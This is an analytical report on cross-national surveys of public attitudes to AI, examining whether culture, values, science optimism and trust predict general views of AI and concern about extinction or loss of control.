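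It isn't clear whether trust in AI regulators leads people to like AI or the reverse. Someone who likes AI may see little in it that needs regulating, and so find it easy to trust whoever regulates it. General trust in institutions is a better candidate for a predictor, because the question used to measure it doesn't mention AI.

A separate survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which Stanford HAI also reports, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. Trust in AI at work was high in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries. Stanford HAI describes the high-trust group as emerging economies, but the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich, so low national income explains the pattern poorly. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated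 than most Nigerians, but the national differences persisted after the researchers controlled for age and education.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

National averages can differ a great deal even when country explains very little of the variation between individuals. The clearest figures come from *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025), which analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The survey, conducted between October 2019 and March 2020, well before ChatGPT, asked whether the development of AI had been mostly a good or a bad thing for society.

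Rice and Wu excluded the 14.2% of respondents who volunteered another answer, such as "both", or gave none. Of the rest, 65% answered "good", ranging from 43.4% in France to 84.5% in India. The World Economic Forum (2020) included everyone in the same survey and reported a median of 53% "good" and 33% "bad". Excluding the 14.2% makes the public look more favourable, though it may matter less for comparisons between countries.

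Despite the 41-point gap between France and India, the economy a person lived in accounted for only 6.7% of the variation in answers, or 5% after Rice and Wu controlled for individual characteristics. Most of the variation was among people in the same country. With 65% answering "good" overall, a 6.7% share means a typical country lies about 12 points from the average. That is a large difference, but knowing someone's country wouldn't help much in guessing their answer.

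These percentages mean that individualism scores, GDP per capita and every other variable with one value per country could together explain no more than about 5% to 7% of the differences between people on this question. Rice and Wu didn't test any cultural scores, so culture's share could be much smaller. Cultural values measured in each person could explain more, because people within a country also differ in their values.

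Rice and Wu used an analysis of covariance and a logistic regression, both of which included the respondent's economy, sex, age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions, opinion of science and exposure to science news. About 22,400 people had answered all the questions used in the models. The analysis of covariance explained 14% of the variation in opinions of AI.

Among the individual characteristics, opinion of science mattered most. Holding the other variables constant, a one-step increase on a three-step scale multiplied the odds of a favourable answer by 1.72. An example of one step is going from thinking that science has had equally good and bad effects to thinking that its effects are mostly good. This would raise a 65% chance of calling AI good to about 76%. One more point on a four-point scale of trust in institutions multiplied the odds by 1.66, and men's odds were 1.53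 times women's.

The results were fairly consistent when Rice and Wu fitted the model separately in each place.

| Predictor | Average odds ratio across the 20 separate models | Economies where it was significant |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks science has positive effects | 1.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Trusts institutions | 1.75 | 17 of 20 |
| Male | 1.54 | 13 of 20 |
| More education | 1.16 | 11 of 20 |
| More religious | 0.86 | 11 of 20 |
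| Older (per year) | 1.00 | 6 of 20 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that more religious people were less favourable to AI. The trust scale averages trust in several institutions. Trust in business leaders had the strongest relation to opinions of AI, and trust in the military had none. This suggests that opinions of AI depend more on trust in the people who build and sell it than on a generally trusting outlook. Age made almost no difference, unlike in Pew's later surveys, but those asked a different question, and young people had no chatbots in 2020.

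### Tests of cultural scores

*Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 20 Countries* (Wang, 2025) combined individual and country-level factors. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a large study building on Hofstede's dimensions, and reports that it found AI perception depends on individual differences rather than cultural context. This one-sentence summary includes no effect sizes, so it supports the general direction of Rice and Wu's result but gives little indication of how weak the cultural effects were.

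In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country. Participants rated their fear of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist on a scale from 0 to 100. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. In all 20 countries, AI judges were the most feared or second most feared of the six.

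India had both the most favourable opinion of AI in Rice and Wu's data and some of the highest fear in this study. The surveys were done years apart with different kinds of samples, and Indian respondents may use the upper end of rating scales more, which would raise their fear scores. People can also think AI is good for society and still dread having an AI judge.

Fear differed between countries by more than chance would produce. Dong and colleagues drew 20 random groups of 500 people from the whole sample and compared them with the real countries. Across the six occupations, the variance between the groups' average fear ranged from 1.0 to 4.2, while the variance between the countries' averages ranged from 13.2 to 37.1.

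The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much individuals differ. The variance of the average of 500 randomly chosen people is about one five-hundredth of the variance between individuals. If the averages of the imaginary countries typically have a variance of 2, the variance between individuals is about 1,000, or a standard deviation of about 32 points on the 100-point scale. Differences between real countries then make up roughly 1% to 4% of the total variance, a smaller share than in Rice and Wu's data, though this is again approximate.

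Dong and colleagues then tested whether 11 national indices correlated with fear in each occupation. The indices included GDP, religiosity, the rule of law, national AI development and five of Hofstede's dimensions, including individualism. None of the 66 correlations was significant. Chance alone would be expected to produce about three significant results at the usual 5% threshold, although the tests overlap too much for that figure to be precise.

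With 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate correlations. The list also left out uncertainty avoidance, the dimension with the most disputed meaning. The result still fits the theories poorly, because individualist worries about autonomy should show up in fear of AI in human jobs.

Dong and colleagues' own explanation did better, at least for averages. Participants rated how much each job needs eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, and how far AI could ever have them. The more of a job's requirements they thought AI could meet, the less they feared it, though the effect was tiny. Each extra trait lowered fear by about one point out of 100, and the model explained 0.4% of the variation. When the researchers used averages for each occupation in each country, the same idea explained 40% of the variation.

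The difference arises partly because averaging removes individual noise and partly because the 40% includes differences between occupations as well as countries. When Dong and colleagues controlled for some occupations being more frightening than others in every country, the figure fell to 15%. A mechanism can therefore explain a good part of a national pattern and still be nearly useless for predicting what any one person thinks.

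Culture might also affect why people like AI, even if it doesn't change how much they like it on average. For example, two countries could like AI equally, with usefulness mattering most in one and friends' opinions in the other. In a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Wang and others (2026) ask whether national culture moderates the influences on AI adoption, such as how useful people find a tool.

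Existing studies leave room for culture to moderate the effect of usefulness on the intention to use AI. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*, another meta-analysis, notes that usefulness strongly affected the intention to use ChatGPT in some studies but had no direct effect in others. But it also mentions non-random samples and narrow settings, which could explain the disagreement without culture. Even if culture does moderate the effect, that finding would be hard to apply to concern about catastrophic risk, which isn't a decision about whether to use a tool.

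Cultural scores are better at predicting what countries do with AI. Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026) found that individualism and long-term orientation are associated with greater national AI readiness, while power distance (acceptance of unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance are associated with less. By contrast, the usual theory predicts that individualist countries will resist AI. However, a country can be well prepared for a technology that its citizens dislike, so readiness doesn't measure public attitudes.

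### Predictors worth trying on catastrophic concern

In these studies, national income and Hofstede's scores don't reliably predict attitudes to everyday AI. Personal values may do better, and the World Values Survey measures them directly. The following individual-level predictors are reliable enough to test on concern about catastrophic risk. The brackets show the direction in which each should predict concern on the one-attitude account.

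- Optimism about science, the strongest individual predictor in Rice and Wu's study and significant in 19 of 20 economies (less concern).
- Trust in institutions, especially business leaders (less concern).
- Sex. Men were more favourable in 13 of Rice and Wu's 20 economies, and in many of the countries in Pew's 2025 survey women were more likely to be mainly concerned (less concern among men).
- Education, with household income as a weaker companion (less concern). The effects are small, and better-off people in middle-income countries are more likely to expect job losses.
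- Having heard a lot about AI, or using it often (less concern). The pattern appears in many countries, but liking AI may be what leads people to read about it and use it.
- Age, with some doubt (more concern among older people). In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, older adults were more concerned in 18 of 25 countries. By 2026 the gap had closed in the United States, where the share of under-35s who were mainly concerned rose from 40% to 55% in two years.

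## Values surveys and the question of whether AI is good for humanity

The World Values Survey asks each respondent about religion, authority, family, trust and politics, so researchers can compare people who live in the same place but hold different values. Wave 8, which began in January 2024, includes a question about AI. Flanders and Nungsari used the answers of 40,960 people in 24 places, from Bangladesh and Nigeria to Sweden and the United States, to find which values are associated with a favourable view of AI. South Korea, China, India and Germany are not among the 24.

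Flanders and Nungsari's October 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed and uses a provisional release of the data. They call the analysis exploratory. They also relied heavily on AI tools to write code and draft the text, though they calculated the results with scripts they have published. They reran much of the analysis in different ways, and the results that kept recurring deserve more confidence.

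### What the AI question measures

Interviewers ask respondents whether AI is good or bad for humanity (Q121). Respondents can answer favourably or unfavourably or say they have not heard of AI, and interviewers can also record "don't know" or no answer. In the weighted sample, 47% were favourable, 35% were unfavourable, 12% had not heard of AI and 5% did not know. Flanders and Nungsari's main results include only the people who chose a side, which raises the favourable share to 57%.

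The word "humanity" broadens the question beyond everyday acceptance, but respondents can answer unfavourably without having catastrophe in mind. One may be thinking of hospitals, another of jobs and a third of extinction, and the data don't show which.

The missing middle option also matters. In the late 1990s, the World Values Survey included a middle option when it asked whether scientific advances would help or harm mankind in the long run. In Voxdash's tabulation, *In the long run*, 57% answered "help", 20% "harm" and 23% "some of each". If the survey had made the mixed group choose, the share answering "help" could have been anywhere from 57% to 80% with no change in people's opinions.

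Other questionnaires measure positive and negative views of AI separately. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers rate their agreement that AI "will destroy humankind" and, in another item, that it "will benefit humankind". The ATAI, a five-item scale described in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, gives separate scores for acceptance and fear of AI. The longer General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale also has two scores because its positive and negative items do not form a single dimension, as *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* explains. One of the negative items, listed in *AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy*, is "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people."

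Flanders and Nungsari call Q121 "the single AI item" in their analysis, and none of the 11 value measures they built from 192 other questions concerns losing control of AI. The closest in name, human agency, covers personal autonomy, political voice and membership of civic groups. Their results are therefore about how people evaluate AI in general, and any conclusion about concern over catastrophic risk is an inference.

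### Optimism about science and technology

Flanders and Nungsari first pooled everyone who chose a side and trained a model to predict their answers from 287 other survey variables. The model consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The researchers left out variables that would identify a respondent's country, such as language or region, and gave every country equal weight. They tested the model on respondents held back from training.

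For a randomly chosen pair of one favourable and one unfavourable person from the held-back group, the model gives the favourable person the higher score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's answers on other subjects are therefore fairly informative about their view of AI, but the model gets many people wrong.

The strongest predictor was Q118, which asks whether science and technology make the world better or worse. It seems to come from a Wave 7 question, reproduced in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), on whether "the world is better off, or worse off, because of science and technology". People who were more optimistic about science than their compatriots were more likely to call AI good for humanity. This compares people within countries, so it avoids the ecological fallacy.

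Calling the science question (Q118) the "strongest" predictor can overstate its importance, however. When Flanders and Nungsari removed it and refitted the model, accuracy on the same test fell only from 77% to 75%. Other answers evidently contained much of the same information. The refitted model relied on education, email use, openness to immigration and willingness to leave decisions to experts, among other things.

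Flanders and Nungsari argue that the link between the two questions is meaningful rather than circular, because AI raises issues that earlier technologies did not, such as machines acting on their own. AI does raise new issues, but both questions ask for an overall verdict on something new, and a cheerful person may answer both favorably. By 2024, many people may also have thought of AI when they heard the words "science and technology", in which case their opinion of AI would partly have caused their answer to Q118.

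To see whether the same predictors mattered everywhere, Flanders and Nungsari fitted a separate model for each country ten times, each time with a different random split of the respondents. Q118 was among the top ten predictors at least once in all 24 countries, and in at least half of the fits in 20 of them. Appearing once in ten fits is a weak test, but the next most frequent predictor, a question on gender, passed it in only eight countries.

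The rest of the national rankings were unstable. Two top-ten lists typically shared only about four predictors. A ranking of what drives AI opinion in Peru, for example, would therefore be unreliable beyond its first entry or two.

In the last and hardest prediction test, Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 23 countries and used it to predict answers in the remaining one, repeating this for every country. The average score fell to 65%, and the lowest was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Scores were below 55% in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, where the patterns the model had learned elsewhere about who likes AI were almost useless.

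### Eleven value profiles

A prediction model shows only which answers matter for the prediction, so Flanders and Nungsari also sorted all the respondents into groups by values and social position to see whether people with similar values have similar opinions of AI. They left the AI question out of the sorting because groups built partly from opinions of AI would be bound to differ in those opinions.

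The researchers started with 243 questions asked in every country, compressed the answers into ten dimensions and repeatedly merged respondents who were close to one another. They settled on 11 groups because that number separated the groups most clearly. They looked at what each group thought of AI only after forming the groups.

| Value profile, in plain terms | Share of sample | Favourable to AI | What went with a favourable answer inside the profile |
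|---|---|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, distrustful of institutions | 9.3% | 62.2% | Science optimism, trust in institutions |
| Religious, well resourced, active in associations | 6.0% | 60.7% | Science optimism |
| Religious mainstream | 12.7% | 60.6% | Science optimism, liberal views on personal choices |
| Religious, strict about morality, poorer, in favour of redistribution | 18.4% | 60.3% | Nothing clear |
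| Tolerant of rule-breaking, in favour of force and authority | 5.1% | 59.0% | Science optimism |
| Civic joiners who trust institutions | 7.7% | 56.4% | Science optimism, frequent use of information sources |
| Moderately secular and open | 8.8% | 55.2% | Science optimism, trust in institutions, resources, openness, secular reasoning |
| Very secular, liberal and cosmopolitan | 9.9% | 54.1% | Science optimism, resources, less support for redistribution |
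| Poorer, rarely active in public life, in favour of order | 8.3% | 53.1% | Science optimism |
| Closed to outsiders | 4.9% | 51.1% | Resources |
| Religious and socially traditional | 8.8% | 49.1% | Science optimism, trust in institutions, resources, frequent use of information sources |

The share of favourable respondents ranges from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles, and the order doesn't follow a scale from traditional to modern. The most favourable group is secular, but the next three are religious, and the very secular and cosmopolitan group is below average. Religion distinguishes the least favourable group from the secular ones, but it can't explain why that group is 11 points less favourable than another religious group.

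Even so, profiles account for only 0.7% of the variation in opinions of AI, so a typical profile is about four points from the average. Country explained 6.7% in Rice and Wu's data from 2019 and 2020, although the two studies used different questions and samples.

Within nine of the 11 profiles, people who were more optimistic about science were more likely to view AI favourably. Flanders and Nungsari compared people with others in their own country and held the other values constant. One standard deviation more optimism raised the probability of a favourable answer by about 5 percentage points in the well-resourced religious profile and by 17 in the very secular and cosmopolitan one.

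The group most favourable to AI has less confidence in institutions than average, but within that group, the more trusting members were more favourable. The group's low average confidence is therefore weak evidence that distrust makes people like AI.

Flanders and Nungsari suggest that trust could make people either more or less favourable to AI. Someone who trusts institutions may expect them to manage AI well, while someone who thinks officials are corrupt may welcome a machine that replaces them. Flanders and Nungsari couldn't test either idea because the survey has no question about whether people want AI to replace anybody. In the pooled model, trust in other people was linked to favourable answers, whereas having more confidence in government than one's compatriots have could make the predicted answer less favourable. A person who hopes AI will replace officials and a person who trusts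 officials to control it might give the same answer to Q121 but quite different answers about whether humans will stay in charge.

### Values that seem to change sign

Flanders and Nungsari's main example of a value whose association with views of AI changes direction between groups is secular reasoning, meaning distance from religious authority and inherited obligations. People with more of it were more favourable to AI among the moderately secular, but appeared to be less favourable among the civic joiners. One possible explanation they offer is that the first group sees AI as freedom from old authorities, while the second sees it as a handover of decisions by accountable human institutions.

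The evidence for the reversal is thin. The positive association remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, but the negative one did not, so the true association among civic joiners could be zero. In the main analysis, the differences in secular reasoning across the 11 profiles, taken together, were also not statistically significant. None of the values that Flanders and Nungsari single out has a clearly positive association in one profile and a clearly negative one in another.

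The profiles are also somewhat arbitrary. When Flanders and Nungsari rebuilt them with slightly different settings, the new groupings only partly matched the original, scoring between 0.43 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Eight of the 11 value measures had effects that differed significantly across the original profiles. Only science optimism did so in all three alternative versions, while secular reasoning did so in two.

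Science optimism matters more in some settings than in others, and this is the only such difference that held up in every check. A change in strength is less striking than a change in sign, but it still helps test whether one attitude underlies both general evaluation of AI and concern about catastrophic risk.

### Religious-traditional countries

Flanders and Nungsari also grouped the 24 countries by their mix of profiles and their average values, again without using opinions about AI. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco formed a religious-traditional group. Ten countries, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, formed a secular group with more liberal values. The remaining ten, including Bolivia and South Africa, were mixed.

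The third column below is an approximation, calculated by multiplying the first two so that it counts people who had not heard of AI as well as those who chose a side.

| Group of countries | Favourable, among those who chose a side | Chose a side, rather than "not heard of AI" | Favourable, among both | Effect of one standard deviation more science optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional (4) | 65.7% | 82.5% | About 54% | No clear effect |
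| Mixed (10) | 57.3% | 87.0% | About 50% | +8.0 points |
| Secular (10) | 61.0% | 94.2% | About 57% | +14.3 points |

The religious-traditional countries had the highest favourable average despite low optimism about science, so such optimism is evidently not necessary for a public to think well of AI. But part of their lead comes from who answered. When people who had not heard of AI are included, the religious-traditional countries fall to second, slightly behind the secular countries. "Don't know" answers are a bigger problem. Depending on how Flanders and Nungsari treated them, the share of people in a country who counted as having an opinion changed by as much as 32 points.

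Four countries are also very few, and the groups may change as more data arrive, especially from Europe, where only Andorra, Greece, Slovakia and Sweden have data so far. According to the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023), the two projects planned joint fieldwork there for 2026 and 2027.

### From "good for humanity" to fear of catastrophe

Of the predictors of people's overall view of AI, science optimism seems the most likely to also predict concern about catastrophic risk, but we can't tell from its association with Q121 whether it does. Suppose 30 of 100 science optimists and 60 of 100 science pessimists call AI bad for humanity. In each group, ten do so because they fear extinction, and the others because of jobs, schools or religion. Science optimism then predicts answers to Q121, but optimists and pessimists are equally likely to call AI bad because they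 fear extinction. The comparison also leaves out anyone who fears extinction but calls AI good on balance.

Optimism about science might even increase concern about catastrophic AI risk. People who believe science can achieve almost anything may find it easier to believe that someone will build a machine more capable than its makers, while people who think science is overrated may expect such a machine not to work.

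The one-attitude account rules this out. Given the figures above, it predicts that science optimism will reduce concern most in the secular countries, a little over half as much in the mixed countries, and hardly at all in the religious-traditional ones. If science optimists in Egypt or Bangladesh were much less afraid of catastrophe than their neighbours but no more favourable to AI in general, something other than liking AI would have to explain the difference.

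## The 2023 nine-country poll that asked about both benefits and extinction

The World Values Survey has a question about AI in general but none about catastrophe. A 2023 UK government poll has questions on both. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned it ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries between 9 and 13 October.

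The levels of concern the poll found are dated, because it took place before ChatGPT was a year old and before the AI incidents and industry warnings of 2025 and 2026. But it is one of the few surveys that asked the same people about AI's benefits, loss of human control and extinction, and that included samples from Japan, Singapore and South Korea. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 31% of the questions went specifically to people in the United States and another 10% to people in the UK.

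### What people answered

The extinction question used a statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Across the nine countries polled, agreement with the statement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's summary quotes the statement without the words "from AI", which is probably an abridgement. If respondents also saw it without those words, some may have been thinking of extinction in general.

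At most 13% of people in any country disagreed with the statement. Since no more than 56% agreed, at least 31% in every country took neither side, and in Germany at least 47% did. Germans were less likely than South Koreans to agree, but few of them disagreed. If 13% disagreed in both countries, then among people who took a side, 81% of South Koreans and 75% of Germans agreed, a gap of 6 points, compared with 16 among all respondents.

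The summary reports only that more than half of respondents in nearly all of the countries were worried about loss of control. Dreksler and colleagues give the figures for the UK and the US, where 61% and 63% were fairly or very worried. Slightly more people in both countries, between 67% and 70%, were worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI's help.

Deltapoll also asked whether AI has more risks or more benefits. The table shows which answer was more common, the shares for the UK and the US, and the summary's information on agreement with the extinction statement.

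| Country | Interviews | More common answer | Agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,142 | More benefits | 56% |
| Italy | 1,136 | More benefits | 40% to 56% |
| Singapore | 1,134 | More benefits | 40% to 56% |
| Canada | 1,114 | More risks | 40% to 56% |
| France | 1,120 | More risks | 40% to 56% |
| Japan | 1,137 | More risks | 40% to 56% |
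| UK | 1,090 | More risks (48% against 38%) | 40% to 56% |
| US | 1,126 | More risks (49% against 34%) | 40% to 56% |
| Germany | 1,164 | More risks | 40% |

The difference between South Korea and Germany is the hardest to explain with the one-attitude account, because the public that saw more good in AI was also more likely to call extinction a global priority.

### Sampling error and the 16-point gap

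For a single percentage *p* from *n* randomly chosen people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives margins of 2.9 points for South Korea and 2.8 for Germany. The margin for the difference between the two countries is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or 4.0 points. The true gap would then lie between 12 and 20 points.

Deltapoll weighted the answers to match each country's adult population, which usually makes estimates less precise. Even if the weighting halved the effective size of both samples, the gap would still be between 10 and 22 points.

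The 16-point difference between South Korea and Germany is much larger than sampling error would be likely to produce, even though the comparison picks out the highest and lowest of nine countries. If all nine publics had agreed at the same rate, the highest and lowest samples would differ by more than about 6.5 points only one time in 20.

The formula assumes that everyone in a country was equally likely to be interviewed, which is not true of online polls. Ipsos (2023), which ran an online survey in 30 countries just before Deltapoll's, warned that its Singapore sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the population. It gave no such warning for South Korea, Japan, Germany or Italy. This makes Singapore's favourable view of AI less certain but doesn't affect the comparison between South Korea and Germany.

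### Nine countries and two rankings

One could test whether South Korea and Germany are part of a wider pattern by computing the rank correlation, across the nine countries, between agreement with the extinction statement and the benefit balance (the share who saw more benefits minus the share who saw more risks). The correlation would be negative if countries that liked AI more tended to fear it less.

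Calculating the exact correlation requires every country's figures, and the Centre published data tables alongside its summary. The summary alone gives only the limits of the correlation. Italy, Singapore and South Korea must rank in the top three on benefit balance, because they are the only countries where benefits led. South Korea ranks first on the extinction statement and Germany last, but the summary does not give the order of the other seven.

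The highest possible correlation is 1, since nothing in the summary prevents the two orders from being identical. The lowest comes from making the orders as different as the known facts allow. South Korea would have to be third on benefit balance and Germany fourth, while Italy and Singapore would have to be just above Germany on the extinction statement. The squared differences in rank then add up to 188, so

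ρ = 1 − (6 × 188)/(9 × 80) = −0.57.

The correlation therefore lies between −0.57 and 1. It could be negative, but any negative correlation in this range would be too weak to be statistically significant, which with nine countries requires about −0.7 or stronger.

South Korea and Germany are only weak evidence of a positive relation, because chance alone would often produce the same pattern. If the two rankings were unrelated, the country that came first on extinction would be one of the three benefit-minded countries with probability 3/9, and the country that came last would then be one of the six risk-minded countries with probability 6/8. Multiplying these gives a one in four chance of both.

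Fixing what the summary reveals and placing the remaining countries at random gives an average rank correlation of 0.30, all of which comes from South Korea and Germany.

### What the same people thought

In the UK, 61% were worried about losing control of AI, but only 48% thought its risks were greater than its benefits. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 13% of British adults must have been worried about losing control without thinking the risks outweighed the benefits. In the US, the figure is at least 14%.

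These people could all have been undecided about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, since 14% of people in the UK and 17% in the US took neither side. But some people must have both worried about cyberattacks and seen AI as beneficial overall. If 70% of British adults were worried about cyberattacks and 38% thought AI did more good than harm, at least 8% of adults held both views, or about a fifth of those who saw more benefits.

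A single attitude toward AI also fits the British and American answers poorly. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the poll's emotion question, 29% of British respondents and 23% of American ones described themselves as nervous about AI, a larger gap than sampling error would normally produce. Yet worry about losing control was almost the same in the two countries, and if anything slightly higher in the United States.

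The individual answers could provide stronger evidence than this. Within each country, one could compare how many people agreed with the extinction statement among those who saw more benefits and those who saw more risks. In the UK, these groups would contain about 410 and 520 people, so a difference of more than about 6 percentage points would be statistically significant. Repeating the comparison in all nine countries would give nine separate tests of the one-attitude account, and each would avoid the ecological fallacy because it compares individuals rather than country averages.

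### Priority and expectation

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can still agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

British polls from the same year suggest that many people who agreed with the statement favoured precaution against extinction without expecting it. Public First, a UK research firm, found that 48% of the British public agreed with the statement and 12% disagreed. But in a Public First poll from early 2023, which Dreksler and colleagues cite, only 20% of British adults saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years. Civilisation can break down without everyone dying, so presumably more people see a risk of that than of extinction. The fifty-year limit may have lowered the figure, and alarming news came out in the months between the polls, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole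 gap.

South Korea could therefore have come first for reasons that have little to do with fear. More South Koreans may believe that governments should manage new technologies together. The comparison with nuclear war may also mean something different to people who live beside a nuclear-armed state. It isn't obvious whether this would raise their agreement or lower it, since some might think AI trivial next to nuclear war.

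The loss-of-control question asked about worry, which is closer to catastrophic concern. It doesn't measure the same thing as the priority statement. In both the UK and the US, at least 61% of people were worried about losing control, but at most 56% agreed that extinction should be a priority. Some people may picture loss of control as a malfunctioning car or a chatbot that ignores instructions, and see no link with extinction.

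Worry questions are also ambiguous, as Dreksler and colleagues point out. Respondents may be reporting how worried they are, given how likely they think the event is, or how worried they would be if it happened. On the second reading, nearly everyone should be worried about losing control of AI, even people who are sure it will never happen. The Centre's summary doesn't give South Korean or German figures for this question, so we can't tell from it whether South Koreans were more afraid than Germans.

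### Habits of answering

A country could also rank at the top because its respondents tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. Deltapoll's other agree-or-disagree questions allow a partial check. The share agreeing that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore, and support for a government-backed safety institute ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy.

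Japan had the lowest agreement on the two questions that weren't about extinction, which fits its low rates of agreement in Ipsos's later surveys. If a general reluctance to agree had determined the answers on extinction, Japan should have been lowest there too, but Germany was. South Korea had the highest agreement on extinction but not on either of the other questions.

A general habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to explain the 16-point gap, but this doesn't rule it out, because South Korea could have been a close second on both of the other questions and Germany a close second-to-last. For habit to produce the whole gap, South Koreans would also have had to lead Germans by about 16 points on those questions. The nine countries span only 17 points on testing and 14 on the institute, so South Korea would have had to be level with the leaders and Germany level with Japan.

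A preference for the middle of the scale is harder to rule out, since nearly half or more of Germans took no side. Germans may choose "neither agree nor disagree" when they haven't thought about an issue, while South Koreans who also haven't thought about it may agree out of politeness. Translation may also have affected the answers, since people in both countries presumably read the statement in their own languages, and "extinction" and "mitigating" may sound more technical in one than in the other.

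The question on risks and benefits offers opposing answers, so a habit of agreeing should affect responses less and probably doesn't explain South Korea's favourable view of AI.

Differences between polls within a single country can be as large as those between South Korea and Germany. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Three months later, no more than 56% of Deltapoll's US sample did. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed, the same as in Germany. The polls sampled different groups (voters, students and adults in general) and may have offered different answer options. Deltapoll used one questionnaire in one week across all its countries, so its ranking of countries is more reliable than its percentages.

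### The cultural theories and later polls

On risks and benefits, Italy's leading answer matched Singapore's and South Korea's, while Japan's matched that of most of the Western countries, so the results don't divide neatly into East and West. South Korea and Japan both score high on uncertainty avoidance but had opposite leading answers, so uncertainty avoidance does not seem to determine how a public weighs AI's risks against its benefits. All nine countries are rich, so the poll cannot show whether national income matters.

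Individualism matches the results better, at least for the two countries at the extremes. South Korea usually scores as much more collectivist than Germany, and it was higher on both questions. That is consistent with the idea that collectivists welcome useful AI but take a threat to the whole group more seriously. But two countries, singled out only because they ranked first and last, are not enough to confirm it.

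Countries' positions on general attitudes may not be stable either. Italy was one of the three countries where benefits led in 2023, but Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* lists it among the most concerned publics in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, which interviewed Italians by phone. Italians may have changed their minds, or the word "concerned" may have drawn different answers than a comparison of risks and benefits did.

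Germany's low ranking on extinction has held up better. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports on a September 2026 Public First poll that asked people in six Western countries how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than people in the other four countries to see at least a moderate risk. Because this question asked about the size of the risk, Germany's 2023 result probably did not depend on the word "priority".

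Public First has no equivalent check for South Korea, which its 2026 survey of 15 countries left out. The survey, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, included Germany, Japan and Singapore.

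## Polls on extinction and loss of control in 2025 and 2026

Pollsters have asked about AI catastrophe in very few countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* is a database of 1,785 survey questions, grouped by similarity. As of August 2025, its four groups on extinction, catastrophe and loss of control contained 33 questions, and no group covered more than ten countries. Most of those ten were probably among the nine in the 2023 poll. The three groups on general feelings about AI and the balance of risks and benefits contained 360 questions, and two of them covered 37 countries each.

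Four multi-country polls from 2025 and 2026 add to this evidence. Two covered human extinction, but only in Western countries. A third recorded fears of AI taking control in 15 countries, and the fourth measured how serious people in 33 places think the dangers of AI are, without mentioning extinction.

### How likely people think extinction is

In August 2025 YouGov asked people in Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the UK and the US to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% included AI or robots, and 53% to 65% included nuclear war.

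This question measures how AI compares with other dangers. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% would leave it out if three other causes seemed more likely, and someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still pick AI third. The low figures therefore don't show that few people saw a real risk.

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, Public First polled adults in Canada, France, Germany, Spain, the UK and the US for Politico, asking directly about the size of the risk. At the time, staff at AI companies were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. According to Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site, more than 2,000 people took part in each country, which gives national figures a margin of error of 2.2 points.

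In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, or that there was a significant or moderate risk that it would. On average, 12% chose "almost certainly" and 26% chose "moderate". Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or nonexistent.

Sampling error doesn't explain the ten-point spread. If people in all six countries had been equally worried, the highest and lowest samples would have differed by more than about 4.5 points only one time in 20. Undecided people probably don't explain it either. In 2023, Germany's low agreement with the extinction statement came largely from people who took no side. In 2026, the share who saw little or no risk varied by 11 points between countries, about as much as the share who saw at least a moderate risk. Germany and Spain had the fewest worried people, so they probably had the most sceptics.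 If so, many people there were rejecting the idea of an AI catastrophe rather than declining to answer.

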